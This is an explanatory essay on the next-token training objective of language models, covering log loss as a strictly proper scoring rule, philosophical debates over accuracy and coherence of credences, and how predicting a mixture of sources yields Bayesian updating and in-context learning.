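# Is Next-Token Prediction Rational, and What Model Does It Learn?

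## The training objective and four senses of "rational"

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all started out as such networks. In the first stage of training, they learned to take the opening of an existing document and assign a probability to everything that might come next. Whether this is rational has no single answer, because "rational" has several meanings and could describe more than one thing here. A related question is what a network has to learn about the sources of text, especially its writers, to predict it well.

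### Tokens, contexts and the loss

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens before the predicted one are its context. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the context is "To be or not to", and a model might put its highest probability on "be". It also puts some probability on every other token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to 1.

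A predictor of single tokens is at the same time a predictor of whole texts. Take a text of three tokens, "the cat sat". By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{the, cat, sat}) = P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{sat} \mid \text{the, cat}).$$

If the three factors are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/8, the text has probability 1/4096. Any distribution over texts factorises exactly in this way, and the last factor can depend on everything before it, however long the context. So a next-token predictor need not be short-sighted. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that a model that looked only at the previous token would be very poor. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses a mechanism called attention to make information from many earlier tokens available at each step.

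Training needs a score. The usual one is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the three tokens above cost 4, 5 and 3 bits. The total of 12 bits is also minus the logarithm of 1/4096, so lowering the loss token by token raises the probability of the text as a whole. The next-token objective is to make the average as small as possible:

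$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*<sub>N</sub> are the tokens of the training text, θ stands for the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), and *q*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the network outputs with those weights. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. On average, log loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of each token given its context.

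During training, every context comes from an existing document. Generating text is a different procedure. Someone supplies an opening, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks a token and appends it, and the lengthened text becomes the new context. The network is then predicting partly from its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that critics of "next-token prediction" often conflate the two procedures. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples that a decoding policy produces from it. A decoding policy might always take the most probable token, or it might draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

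A network trained only on the next-token objective is a base model. It continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, then on rewards, often derived from human rankings of its answers. Lin stresses that this post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter. The resulting model still outputs a probability for each next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how an existing document continues. An argument that starts from the formula above therefore applies to base models, and to assistants only with further premises.

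### Four senses of "rational"

Three of the four senses of "rational" concern belief, and one concerns action. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models (2025)* applies the same broad division to language models, separating theoretical from practical rationality.

One sense of "rational" is accuracy. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that if a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. Measuring accuracy therefore requires knowing the outcome. Of the four senses, accuracy fits everyday usage worst, since a sensible person can be wrong. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* retells the philosopher John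 Broome's case of Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her and no way of knowing that it contains salmonella. Her belief that the fish is safe is inaccurate, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Average accuracy over many cases, given the information available in each, is closer to what people mean by "rational", and the training objective measures an average over many cases.

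A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic illustration of how incoherence can lose a person money. If she pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, she has spent $105 and will get back $100 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Incoherence can be detected without knowing whether the proposition is true, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this fact to check language models without an answer key.

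But beliefs can be coherent without being supported by evidence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot. Ali could restore coherence by concluding that he can fly, but his beliefs would be no better supported by his evidence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call coherence among attitudes *structural* rationality and responsiveness to reasons *substantive* rationality. They report that few epistemologists now accept that coherence is all there is to rationality.

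Correct updating concerns how credences change in response to evidence. The Bayesian rule is conditionalisation, which sets the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. Suppose three possibilities have credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence eliminates the first. The other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, keeping their ratio. The resulting credences depend heavily on the prior, the credences held before the evidence came in, so a predictor can update correctly and still predict badly because its prior was poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that after a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors lead to a higher credence that the next raven will be black, and others to a lower one.

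Rationality in the practical sense is choosing means suited to one's ends. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, a person who decides to give up smoking is instrumentally rational if she stops buying cigarettes and irrational if she takes no steps at all. Choosing means depends on credences about what each option will achieve, so faulty beliefs can undermine the choice. Unlike the three senses about belief, the practical sense also presupposes an end. Whether any of these norms applies to a language model is disputed, but they are still useful as standards for assessing its behaviour.

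### Four things the word might describe

People who ask whether next-token prediction is rational may have any of the following in mind.

- The *objective* is a scoring rule together with a body of text. It holds no beliefs, so the only sense that fits it is the practical one: is minimising this loss a good means to whatever its designers want?
- The *ideal minimiser* is the predictor with the lowest expected log loss on the training distribution. It is a mathematical object, a function from contexts to probabilities. For simple artificial sources, such as coins of unknown bias, Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, can compute it.
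- The *trained network* is what the optimisation algorithm actually delivers, with a limited number of weights and a limited amount of data. Nothing guarantees that it reaches the ideal. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* reports a case in which the trained predictor fails on the very distribution that supplied its many training samples.
- The *generated text* comes out of the network and a decoding policy together. It can contain assertions, arguments and plans, and readers judge it by the standards for those.

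A verdict on one of these senses need not apply to another. Suppose a factual question appears in many documents, and 70% of them continue with the right name and 30% with one particular wrong name. The ideal minimiser gives the right name a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, and no other prediction of how the document continues does better on average. Sampling from these probabilities gives a false answer 30% of the time, while always choosing the most probable token gives the right answer every time, even though the predictor is the same.

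Kelsey Piper ran a less tidy version of this experiment for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old and small base model. Instead of answering, it continued the text as if it were the middle of a sentence, adding a clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire". This is historically wrong, since Rutherford B. Hayes was president in 1880 and did not resign. It is harder to fault as a prediction, because a fragment without a question mark could well appear inside a longer sentence in a history book. The invented detail may reflect the weakness of a small network, or it may be an unlucky draw from decent probabilities. One sample is not enough to tell, and judging the network would require examining its probabilities over many contexts.

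### Generative models, written down and not

A generative model describes how data arise in enough detail that one can draw new data from it. In a small example from Feder and Urbanke, one generates a sequence by choosing a coin's bias, either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, then tossing the coin repeatedly and writing a one for each head and a zero for each tail. In another version, the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The coin is the source, and the rule for choosing it is the prior over sources. The researchers know the generative model because they wrote it, but they train their networks only on the zeros and ones.

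An outsider can use a network's predictions to tell which account it has absorbed. After ten ones in a row, the coin under the two-coin account is almost certainly the one with bias 0.8, so the probability of another one is about 0.80. Under the account that allows every bias, the coin could be even more lopsided, and the probability is 11/12, or about 0.92. A network that outputs 0.80 is predicting *as if* from the two-coin account, although that account appears nowhere in its code or training data.

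For ordinary text the designers cannot look up the right answer either, because nobody has a list of every kind of writer, how common each kind is, and how each one writes. Still, a network's predictions amount to a prior over sources and an account of how each source produces text. Together these are the network's implicit generative model. Nobody wrote this model down, so researchers have to recover it from the network's predictions, as with the ten ones, or from its internal states. The two methods can give different kinds of answer, because predictions show what the network's behaviour is equivalent to, and a network could match the two-coin account without containing anything that looks like two coins.

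The phrase has an older technical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call a model implicit if it specifies a random procedure for producing data, as a climate simulator does, but gives no usable formula for the data's probability. A prescribed model states the probabilities explicitly, and they count sequence models for machine translation as prescribed. A language model is also prescribed, since it computes the probability of any text you give it, though its account of where the text came from stays implicit. Language models are also easy to sample from, and Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, allow that some models are both implicit and prescribed.

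### "Just a next-token predictor"

These distinctions help with a familiar dispute over the phrase "just a next-token predictor", which people often use as a debunking argument. As *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes it, the argument is that a model's apparent assertions give no reason to credit it with beliefs, because successful next-token prediction fully explains those assertions. Not everybody who stresses prediction draws this conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who says of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and adds that the noteworthy thing is how much prediction alone can do.

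Piper replies that post-training teaches today's assistants to follow instructions and give answers people approve of, so the phrase no longer describes them. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar argument about function, using the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. A reader commented under Piper's article that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is in the base model. This objection has some force, because even if the post-training reply succeeds for assistants, it doesn't answer the debunkers' claims about the base model.

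Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, by contrast separates what a system was trained to do from what it is, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Evolution optimised human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. He finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On that theory, people are next-sense-datum predictors in the same sense that a language model is a next-token predictor, yet they still do sums by carrying the one. For language models, he cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space and compares lengths by rotating it. Predicting a line break is a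 next-token task, but this mechanism is nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which.

Alexander's distinction between training and mechanism applies to the base model, and it seems right. Millière and Buckner make much the same point when they warn of a "redescription fallacy", which is mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. But Alexander also says that the inside of a language model "probably looks like a world-model", an internal picture of the state of affairs behind the text, and this does not follow from the distinction. If the objective leaves the mechanism open, the mechanism could also be a set of shallow tricks. Only work on trained networks can show how common each kind of mechanism is, and one well-studied circuit for line breaks is not enough.

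The training objective and the training distribution together determine the ideal minimiser. They therefore determine what a perfect predictor would output in every context that can occur in that distribution, however it computes that output.

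## Why the loss rewards accurate probabilities

The ideal minimiser outputs the true probability of every token because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the probabilities a forecaster reported and on what then happened. Write *S*(*q*, *x*) for the penalty on a report *q* when the outcome is *x*, and suppose that outcomes follow a distribution *p*. The rule is strictly proper if reporting *p* has a lower expected penalty than any other report:

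$$\sum_x p(x)\,S(p,x) \;<\; \sum_x p(x)\,S(q,x) \quad \text{for every } q \neq p.$$

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, describes the problem Brier faced. With the same beliefs about tomorrow, a forecaster who must name a single temperature does best to name the most probable one if her employer counts exact hits, the median if he averages the absolute errors, and the mean if he uses root-mean-square error.

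### The proof, and an example

For text, *p* is the distribution of next tokens after a given context. When many sources could have produced that context, *p* is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over them. The expected log loss of a report *q* splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

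*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the true distribution. It doesn't contain *q*, so no predictor can lower it. *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from reporting *q* when the truth is *p*. To show that it is never negative, use the fact that ln *z* ≤ *z* − 1, with equality only at *z* = 1. Put *z* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) and sum over the outcomes that can occur:

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)-1 \;\le\; 0.$$

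The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, measured in nats instead of bits, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every outcome that can occur, in which case *q* assigns no probability to any other outcome. The last inequality requires the reported probabilities to sum to at most 1.

In the earlier example, documents answer a question with the right name 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The table shows the expected penalty for reporting different probabilities of the right name, under log loss and two other rules. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, squares the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the linear rule uses the distance itself.

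| Reported probability | Log loss (bits) | Quadratic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The 0.881 bits in the log-loss column are entirely entropy. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the penalty slightly when the right name comes up (0.152 bits instead of 0.515) but raises it much more when it does not (3.322 bits instead of 1.737). The quadratic rule is also strictly proper, but the linear rule is not. Its expected penalty, 0.7 − 0.4*q*, keeps falling as the reported probability *q* rises, so the best report is certainty. A network trained on the linear rule would learn which continuation is more common but not how much more common.

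Training averages the loss over contexts as well as tokens. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the expected loss as the average entropy plus the average divergence over contexts. Even a perfect predictor therefore has a positive loss wherever the text is uncertain, which makes raw losses hard to compare across texts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. For example, a model may have a lower loss on legal contracts than on chat logs simply because the contracts are easier to predict.

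### Loss as code length

Log loss can also be read as the length of a code. Suppose a source emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two-digit binary codes use 2 bits per symbol. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 use 1.75 bits on average, and a reader can still tell where each one ends. The length of each of these codes is minus the base-2 logarithm of its symbol's probability, so their average length is the entropy of the source. The two-digit code uses 0.25 bits more per symbol, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the uniform one, for which that code would be ideal.

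Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a text compressor. The compressed file is at most about two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss on the text, so better predictors compress better. But the recipient needs the same predictor to decompress the file, and a large network may take up far more space than the text it compresses.

The sender doesn't need to transmit the trained network if the recipient can train an identical copy. Both start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the network's current predictions, the recipient decodes it, and both then train on it in the same way before going on to the next stretch. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each stretch, measured *before* the network trains on it. The statistician Philip Dawid called this kind of scoring prequential, short for "predictive sequential".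 A slow learner's early mistakes all add to the total, and memorising a passage afterwards doesn't reduce the loss already counted for it. In ordinary training, the loss on each new batch is a prequential score during the first pass through the data, but not on later passes, because the weights already reflect the batch. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* makes a similar distinction about its own models, between minimising a proper loss on the data used to fit them and forecasting each item in advance.

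Prequential log loss also measures evidence. A forecaster's total loss determines the probability she gave to the whole sequence. If her total is 10 bits lower than another forecaster's, she gave the sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the probability. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor when the two forecasters represent two hypotheses. The quadratic score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't have this interpretation.

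### Accuracy as a standard for belief

Some philosophers also use scoring rules to explain what makes beliefs rational. In accuracy-first epistemology, accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good as credences, and any other virtue has to derive from it. Richard Pettigrew defends this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. He responds there to a critic who thinks coherence is valuable in itself, arguing that the value of coherence follows from the value of accuracy.

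The philosopher James M. Joyce argues for this by dominance. The person from the previous section has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. Her total quadratic penalty is 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. If her credences were 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, the penalties would be 0.15125 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is more accurate either way, and we can show this without knowing the truth or mentioning bets. With a suitable score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has any such alternative.

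The argument depends on which scores are suitable. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), gives an example where the linear score fails. If someone gives each face of a fair die a credence of 1/6, the average penalty is 10/36 however it lands. If she gives every face a credence of zero, the penalty is only 6/36, even though she is then certain that the die will not land on any face. Joyce excludes such scores by an argument from "immodesty". Someone who knows that the die is fair, and nothing else relevant, should have credences of 1/6. Under the linear score, those credences imply that some others would be more accurate, which gives her a reason not to rely on them. If a score must never do this to clearly rational credences, and if any coherent credences could be rational given some evidence, then the score must be strictly proper.

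Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, reaches proper scores from practical decisions instead. In his example, Alice takes an umbrella only if her credence in rain exceeds 2/5, a threshold that depends on how much she minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying the umbrella. Other decisions have other thresholds. If the proposition is true, a credence of *x* leads her wrong in every decision whose threshold *t* is above *x*, at a cost proportional to 1 − *t*. If it is false, *x* leads her wrong whenever *t* is below *x*, at a cost proportional to *t*. She doesn't know which decisions she will face, so she weights the thresholds by a function *m*(*t*), which combines how likely each one is with how much would be at stake. Her expected losses are then

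$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if true}, \qquad g_0(x)=\int_0^x t\,m(t)\,dt \ \text{ if false}.$$

The statistician Mark Schervish proved that this pair is always a proper score, and a strictly proper one if *m* is positive almost everywhere. A constant *m* gives the quadratic score. With *m*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the integrals are −ln *x* and −ln(1 − *x*), which is log loss. So log loss suits someone who expects the important decisions to depend on whether a probability is very near 0 or very near 1. Levinstein's example is fire insurance, where fire probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 call for different decisions. He adds that log loss fits even this case imperfectly, since nobody acts differently on a probability of one in a million than on one in ten million.

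This matters for language models because a real network never reaches the true distribution, and proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even though they share the same best forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this disagreement persists even with infinite data. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.01, and one model gives it 0.0001 while another gives it 0.05. The first model does better on the quadratic score because its estimate is closer in absolute terms. The second does better on log loss, averaging 0.116 bits against 0.133, because the first model's estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

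*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) points out that any strictly proper score can serve as the training objective, and lists a family of power scores as alternatives to log loss. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a proper score other than log loss because nobody can compute the likelihood of its network's continuous outputs.

### From the score to a norm

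None of these philosophical works is about language models, but one can assemble an argument about next-token prediction from them:

1. Credences are better, as credences, the less inaccurate they are, and the right measures of inaccuracy are strictly proper.
2. Log loss is strictly proper.
3. Next-token training lowers a network's average log loss.
4. So next-token training pushes a network's probabilities towards a standard that rational credences should meet.

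The second and third steps are hard to dispute, but the first is questionable, and so is the fourth step's assumption that a network's outputs are the kind of thing the standard applies to.

The propriety of a score does not show that a network has credences. Waghmare and Ziegel interpret the inequality that defines propriety in two ways. If *p* is what a forecaster believes, a proper score gives her no reason to report anything else. If *p* is the distribution of the data, the score is a way of fitting a model to it, which requires no beliefs. Next-token training fits the second interpretation. So does fitting a two-parameter equation that estimates the chance of rain from air pressure, and nobody thinks the equation has beliefs. A network could have credences without trying to lower its score. Joyce says that human believers don't try to lower theirs either, because believing is not an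 action and the score is a tool third parties use to assess beliefs. But that use applies only to beliefs, so whether a network has credences is a separate question.

Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem that minimising a strictly proper score recovers the true conditional distribution for all contexts except a set with probability zero. So two predictors can have the same expected loss and give opposite answers to a prompt that the training distribution never produces. Predictions in rare contexts are almost as unconstrained, because the expected loss weights each context's divergence by how often that context occurs.

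The gap is much wider with finite data. Nearly every long context in a training set occurs only once, followed by one token. A network with unlimited capacity could minimise the loss on that set by memorising this token and giving it a probability of 1, which is a terrible estimate of *p*. Propriety concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution, so the scoring rule doesn't explain why real networks do well on new contexts. They do well because of how they generalise from the sample. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* widens the range of contexts directly by also scoring predictions from perturbed copies of the training contexts.

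### Does the choice of score carry the argument?

Norton disputes the first premise, objecting that Joyce's argument depends almost entirely on the choice of score and very little on accuracy. If the exponent in the quadratic score is changed from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99, the credences that dominate no longer sum to 1 when there are three or more outcomes. With 28 equally treated outcomes and an exponent of 4, the dominant credences are 1/4 each, and they sum to 7. These scores also penalise distance from the truth, so Norton argues that excluding them because they fail to favour probabilities assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. He thinks Joyce's requirement that a score allow any coherent credences has the same fault, because it turns out to allow only coherent ones.

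In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard raise a related objection to valuing only accuracy. Suppose Sophie knows that a claim has an objective probability of 0.7, and her penalty is the distance between her credence and the truth value, raised to some exponent. Her best credence is about 0.84 if the exponent is 3/2 and about 0.60 if it is 3. Both rules give a perfect score for full confidence in the truth and better scores as credences move towards it. The rules differ in their attitude to risk, and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that stockbrokers might reasonably use the first and doctors the second. Joyce's appeal to immodesty excludes both rules, but only by treating self-trust as a value in addition to accuracy.

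Defenders have several replies. One, which Pettigrew sets out in the encyclopedia, starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that if you are equally confident of each yellow toadstool that it is unwholesome, the best level of confidence is the proportion that are. If a score must agree with this for every set of propositions, add up over propositions and vary continuously, then it must be strictly proper. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that matching proportions is again a value in addition to accuracy. Levinstein concedes that propriety is hard to derive from accuracy alone, so he turns to decisions. His defence assumes that the agent is coherent, so it cannot be used to prove that she should be.

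The critics seem right that accuracy by itself doesn't single out proper scores. But this weakens the case for log loss in training much less than it weakens accuracy-first epistemology. Norton himself calls the older use of these rules, scoring probability forecasts against actual frequencies, benign. Next-token training is one such use. Its designers want probabilities that match how texts continue. The toadstool rule is controversial as a theory of all rational belief, but it describes this aim exactly. A score under which a network should report 0.84 for something that happens 70% of the time would serve this aim badly.

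Softmax, the model's final step, makes the probabilities in each prediction coherent by rescaling the outputs to sum to 1 before the loss is computed. The training loss alone would not ensure coherence, even within a single prediction. The log score that Joyce and Levinstein discuss penalises confidence in false propositions as well as doubt about true ones, but the training loss depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this bare version of the score doesn't support the dominance argument. Under it, a predictor free to give every token a probability of 1 would never be penalised.

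## How predicting many sources becomes Bayesian updating

The right probabilities for the next token depend on where the context came from. A text that opens with "The defendant" could be a court judgment or a crime novel, and the two continue differently. When the source is unknown, the best prediction averages the next-token probabilities of the possible sources, weighting each source by its probability given the context, as calculated by Bayes' rule.

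### The derivation

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance first picks a source *s* with probability π(*s*), the prior. The source then generates the tokens, giving each possible sequence the probability *P*<sub>s</sub>(*x*₁, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>). The network sees the tokens but not the source. Without that information, the probability of a sequence is an average over sources:

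$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_s \pi(s)\,P_s(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

As the previous section showed, the ideal minimiser reports the true probability of each token *x* given its context *c*. That is the probability of the context followed by the token, divided by the probability of the context alone:

$$P(x\mid c)=\frac{P(c,x)}{P(c)}=\frac{\sum_s \pi(s)\,P_s(c)\,P_s(x\mid c)}{\sum_r \pi(r)\,P_r(c)}.$$

Each source's own prediction, *P*<sub>s</sub>(*x* | *c*), appears here multiplied by a weight:

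$$\pi(s\mid c)=\frac{\pi(s)\,P_s(c)}{\sum_r \pi(r)\,P_r(c)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule for the probability of source *s* given the context. The ideal prediction is therefore

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_s \pi(s\mid c)\,P_s(x\mid c),$$

which is the posterior predictive distribution. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the predictor stores a list of sources or applies Bayes' rule to it. The rule falls out of a ratio of two averages.

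In the two-coin example from the first section, the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal odds, so 1,000 training sequences contain about 500 from each coin. Of the 500 from the 0.2 coin, about 20 begin with two heads, and 4 of those continue with a third. Of the 500 from the 0.8 coin, about 320 begin with two heads, and 256 of those continue with a third. In total, 340 sequences begin with two heads and 260 of them continue with a third, which is 13/17, or about 0.765. Bayes' rule gives the same figure: after two heads, the posterior probabilities of the coins are 1/17 and 16/17, and (1/17) × 0.2 + (16/17) × 0.8 = 13/17. A network that merely matches the frequencies in its training data will output this number, because the sequences that begin with a given context already contain the coins in proportion to their posterior probabilities. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi,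 Ma and Wei, 2026) calls such data "Bayes-filtered" for this reason, borrowing the term from earlier work on meta-learning.

If the bias can instead be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, the sums become integrals. The probability of a third head after two is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta}=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

The same evidence therefore leads to different ideal predictions under the two priors:

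| Context | Two coins | Any bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| Two heads | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| Three heads | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Ten heads | 0.800 | 0.917 |

In the two-coin column, the predictions approach 0.8 gradually because the ideal minimiser keeps some weight on the less probable coin. A predictor that always assumed the more probable coin would jump to 0.8 after a single head. The true probability of a second head is 0.68, so its expected loss on the second toss would be 0.058 bits higher than necessary.

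The ideal minimiser is rational in one of the first section's four senses, because it updates correctly, at least in contexts that can occur in training. But its prior is the frequency of each source in the training data. If 90% of the training sequences had come from the 0.2 coin, the ideal prediction after two heads would be 0.584. If someone tosses a coin from her own pocket and types in two heads, a prediction of 13/17 is correct updating, but on a prior that has nothing to do with her coin. If a designer draws eight biases from the uniform prior and generates all the training data from those eight coins, the ideal minimiser averages over only those eight biases, even if the designer had the uniform prior in mind.

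The network also learns in two ways. Training slowly adjusts the weights over many sequences until the network's predictions suit the whole mixture. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the predictions still improve within each new sequence as evidence about its source accumulates, which is called in-context learning.

### Documents as a mixture of sources

Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced this account for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain why GPT-3, a large model of the time, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", it put the highest probability on "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, which look quite unlike ordinary prose.

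In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden "concept", which corresponds to the source. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. For the concept "encyclopedia biography", the states might run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the early sentences and use it to predict the later ones. Xie and colleagues assume that it does this perfectly, so that its outputs are the posterior predictive distribution, averaged over concepts.

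However, prompts differ from typical documents. In a biography, "German" is usually followed by an occupation, but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Such joins between examples are improbable under every concept, including the right one, and they might be less improbable under a rival concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if it is distinguishable from its rivals. Each token of an example carries some evidence for the right concept over a rival, measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The joins can favor a rival by at most a fixed amount per example. If the evidence in an example exceeds that amount for every rival, each rival's probability relative to the right concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

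Suppose, for illustration, that an example supplies 3 bits of evidence on average and a join can take away at most 2. A typical example then at least halves the rival's odds, and ten examples reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. In the limit, the network's most probable answer is the best possible one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its probabilities for the other answers are right. When concepts vary continuously, some rivals are too similar to rule out, but the error still falls as the examples get longer. The inputs help as well as their pairing with outputs, because the names are evidence that the text is about people.

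Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset, GINC, following this pattern. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time into a fixed-size memory. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When they removed the concept structure from the data, in-context learning got much worse. This is good evidence that the mixture matters and that the transformer's design is not the whole explanation.

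In one of their results, larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss. This doesn't follow from the theory, since ideal minimisers would have behaved identically. The difference is probably because prompts made of concatenated examples are rare under the pretraining distribution, and the average loss hardly constrains predictions in rare contexts, as the previous section explained. This limits how well the Bayesian explanation applies to real models. The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be one of those in the training data.

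### From predictions back to a prior

So far we have derived predictions from a prior over sources. Going from predictions back to a prior matters more for working out what model a network learns, because the network outputs only predictions. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti covers one important case.

A predictor's probabilities are exchangeable if the order of the items makes no difference, so that two heads and a tail have the same probability in any arrangement. De Finetti's theorem states that if this holds for sequences of every length, there is exactly one prior Π over the coin's bias θ such that every sequence with *k* heads in *n* tosses has the probability

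$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\Pi(\theta).$$

The predictor gives every sequence the same probability as drawing a bias from Π and tossing that coin repeatedly would, even if nothing in the predictor refers to coins or priors. Take a program that counts *k* heads in *n* tosses and gives the next head the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For two heads and then a tail, it gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For a head, a tail and a head, it gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The rule is exchangeable at every length, so by de Finetti's theorem it corresponds to a prior over biases, in this case the uniform one. The program therefore has the same implicit generative model as a statistician who integrates over every possible bias under that prior, though it does only a few lines of arithmetic.

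The theorem depends on the condition about every length. If you draw two balls without replacement from an urn that holds one black and one white, black-then-white and white-then-black are equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no mixture of coins can produce it, because every coin has some chance of showing the same colour twice, and the urn has none. The sequence can't be extended to a longer exchangeable one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

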